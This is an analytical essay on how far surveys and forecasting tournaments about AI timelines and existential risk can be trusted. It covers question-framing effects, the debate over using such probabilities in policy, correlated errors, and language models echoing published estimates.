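In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached an even chance in 2116. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

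The two questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the people asked about occupations made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about the job hardest to automate may have made full automation seem more distant. But details like these shouldn't move a settled opinion by 69 years.

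The answer format also affected the estimates. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of machines doing every task, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows the same conflict in the raw answers. The median respondent who was asked for a year saw a 50% chance within 20 years, but the median respondent who was asked about 20 years gave only 30%.

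Analysts' choices can also move the date. Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and used medians where Grace and colleagues had used means, and the even-chance date became 2073. Nobody's answer had changed. (He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that medians are.)

AI researchers should find these questions easier than questions about extinction, since they at least work on the technology. If their answers here depend this much on the format of the question, their answers about extinction are unlikely to be much more consistent.

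The forecasts aren't arbitrary, however. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for tasks and occupations both moved closer. The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from about 45 years in the 2016 ESPAI to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. This doesn't fit the common complaint, mentioned in Müller and Bostrom's older survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, that AI predictions cluster about 25 years ahead whenever anyone asks. Researchers seem to respond to events, so the survey is probably better at detecting changes of opinion than at predicting dates.

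### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard these estimates, though they don't object to people making them. They say that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they can do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, and that a probability estimate alone isn't enough.

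They think no past events are similar enough to base a starting probability on. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

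Without similar cases or a theory to base it on, an estimate is a personal judgement, and the only reason left to trust it is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records can't show whether someone overstates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, using a common scoring rule called the logarithmic score.

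That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a little over 100,000 would be enough, or roughly a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the probability of that result would be only

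$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

Researchers can, in principle, find out whether a forecaster overstates small risks, but it is much harder to know whether someone who is accurate about floods and bank failures is also accurate about AI. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report on automated forecasting, notes that even superforecasters' skill doesn't necessarily carry over to other domains.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better by giving a higher estimate. But this doesn't necessarily distort the estimates. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report about 5%, because that is the right probability to act on.

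In discussing bias, they deliberately list only reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could know that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable.

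### Why collect guesses at all?

Katja Grace agrees that researchers' answers are probably not a reliable forecast. In AI Impacts' FAQ she defends collecting them, partly because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The survey shows that the claim is false, and would do so even if every researcher's estimate were wrong. This is her strongest argument, though it supports investigating the risk rather than any particular estimate of it.

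She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that ignores the risk is guessing that it is small, and one that regulates is guessing that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whichever official has to decide.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Explicit probabilities make forecasters accountable because people can track who predicts AI progress well, although this doesn't directly show who predicts extinction well.

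The precision a government needs depends on the decision. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 40 million lives in expectation if the risk is 5%, about 3 million if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 800 if it is one in a million. A cheap measure could be worthwhile at either of the first two figures, so a government could adopt it without deciding whether researchers or superforecasters were right. It would still have to judge whether both groups could have overestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand or more, which can't be determined from a survey.

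The calculation also requires knowing how much the measure would help. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a person's p(doom) doesn't contain this information. Two people who both say 5% may disagree about whether a given law would make things better or worse.

Officials can also misunderstand the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Grace herself advises treating the answers as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis, and not acting on the exact figures.

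### What averaging can and can't fix

Most individual respondents must be badly wrong, simply because they disagree so much. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. To see when this works, split each person's answer $x_i$ into the true value $t$, an error $b$ that everyone shares, and a personal error $e_i$. The average of all the answers is then

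$$\bar{x} = t + b + \bar{e}$$

Personal errors go in both directions, so averaging mostly cancels them out. In 2023, 1,321 respondents answered ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment. Averaging that many answers makes personal errors about 36 times smaller, so a typical error of 20 percentage points shrinks to about half a point. Averaging doesn't reduce the error that respondents share, however many people answer.

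Even a modest overlap in people's errors greatly reduces the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ respondents are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 researchers are worth about five, and inviting ten thousand more would still leave the number at about five.

Nobody knows how correlated the respondents' errors are, because measuring those errors requires knowing the true risk. The spread of the answers doesn't show it either, since a shared error moves everyone's answer by the same amount. But there are good reasons to expect some correlation. Researchers read many of the same papers and news stories, and none of them has seen how a government would react to an AI system it couldn't control.

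Narayanan and Kapoor expect the shared error to make estimates too high. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology can change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. But the shared error could also make estimates too low, because worried people may stay out of the field and those who build AI have reasons to believe that their work is safe.

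### How accurate have forecasters been so far?

The 2022 forecasting tournament had 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the forecasts. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

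| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. All four outcomes resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong on all four. The experts' better forecasts are therefore not four independent successes.

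An earlier contest, which Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

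The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better forecasts on AI may be due as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

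In the tournament, the medians of participants' forecasts were more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. But the medians didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and taking the median couldn't correct the AI forecasts, because most participants had erred in the same direction.

#### Does accuracy go with a higher or lower estimate of risk?

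The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. People who predicted the near future well were about as worried about extinction as people who predicted it badly. The test could have hidden a modest correlation, though, because thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, especially when many of them concern unlikely events that didn't happen.

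The tournament's results give people a reason to expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did in 2022, which could indirectly raise their estimates of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its standing panel in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only those two scenarios. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 10% to 30% because of the tournament's results, her overall estimate should rise from 2.8% to 4.4%.

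This reasoning assumes that the 2% and the 10% are right, and no result on a mathematics test can show whether they are. A forecaster might predict every AI capability correctly and still be wrong about whether capable systems would seek power or whether people would stop them in time.

Forecasts of smaller AI disasters are more relevant, but they may not settle the dispute either. The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. Because superforecasters gave such an event a higher probability than experts did, its occurrence wouldn't show that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction were wrong.

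Extrapolating from past harm doesn't help much. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's technology, and people are worried about future systems. It is also unclear how quickly forecasts lose accuracy as they look further ahead, and the tournament's extinction questions run to 2100. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion.

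### When survey answers come back as confirmation

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the median among AI researchers in December 2024. Readers could easily take this as independent support for the researchers' estimate, or even as a warning from the models.

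Kauk warns against that interpretation. Language models learn from human writing, including news about earlier surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models also agreed with each other far more than people do. The middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers in the 2023 survey. (Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the range a little.) Such close agreement on such a hard question would be unlikely among many independent judges, but might well occur among models that had learned from the same text.

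The exact match with the December 2024 median is probably a coincidence. AI Impacts did not publish that result until September 2026, and half of the models came out before March. But 10% was already a common estimate. For years, reports on ESPAI had stressed how many researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and public figures had given similar numbers.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate but a higher upper limit. Perhaps more capable models assess the danger better, but they may also have learned more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

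Counting repeated evidence as new can greatly distort a conclusion. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability that AI will end humanity, or odds of 1 to 99, and considers each expert survey strong enough to double the odds. Three independent surveys would raise the odds to 8 to 99, or about 7.5%. If the second and third surveys only repeat the first, the odds should rise to just 2 to 99, or about 2%.

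Respondents can also repeat published numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the medians from the 2022 tournament will influence later forecasters, particularly when organisers reward them for predicting what others will say. Estimates could then move closer together even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. ESPAI has a milder version of this problem, because researchers may have seen earlier results in the news or through the links in its invitations. A researcher who has read that her colleagues say 5% may well give the same answer if she has no better estimate, and the organisers of the next survey will count it as another expert's opinion.
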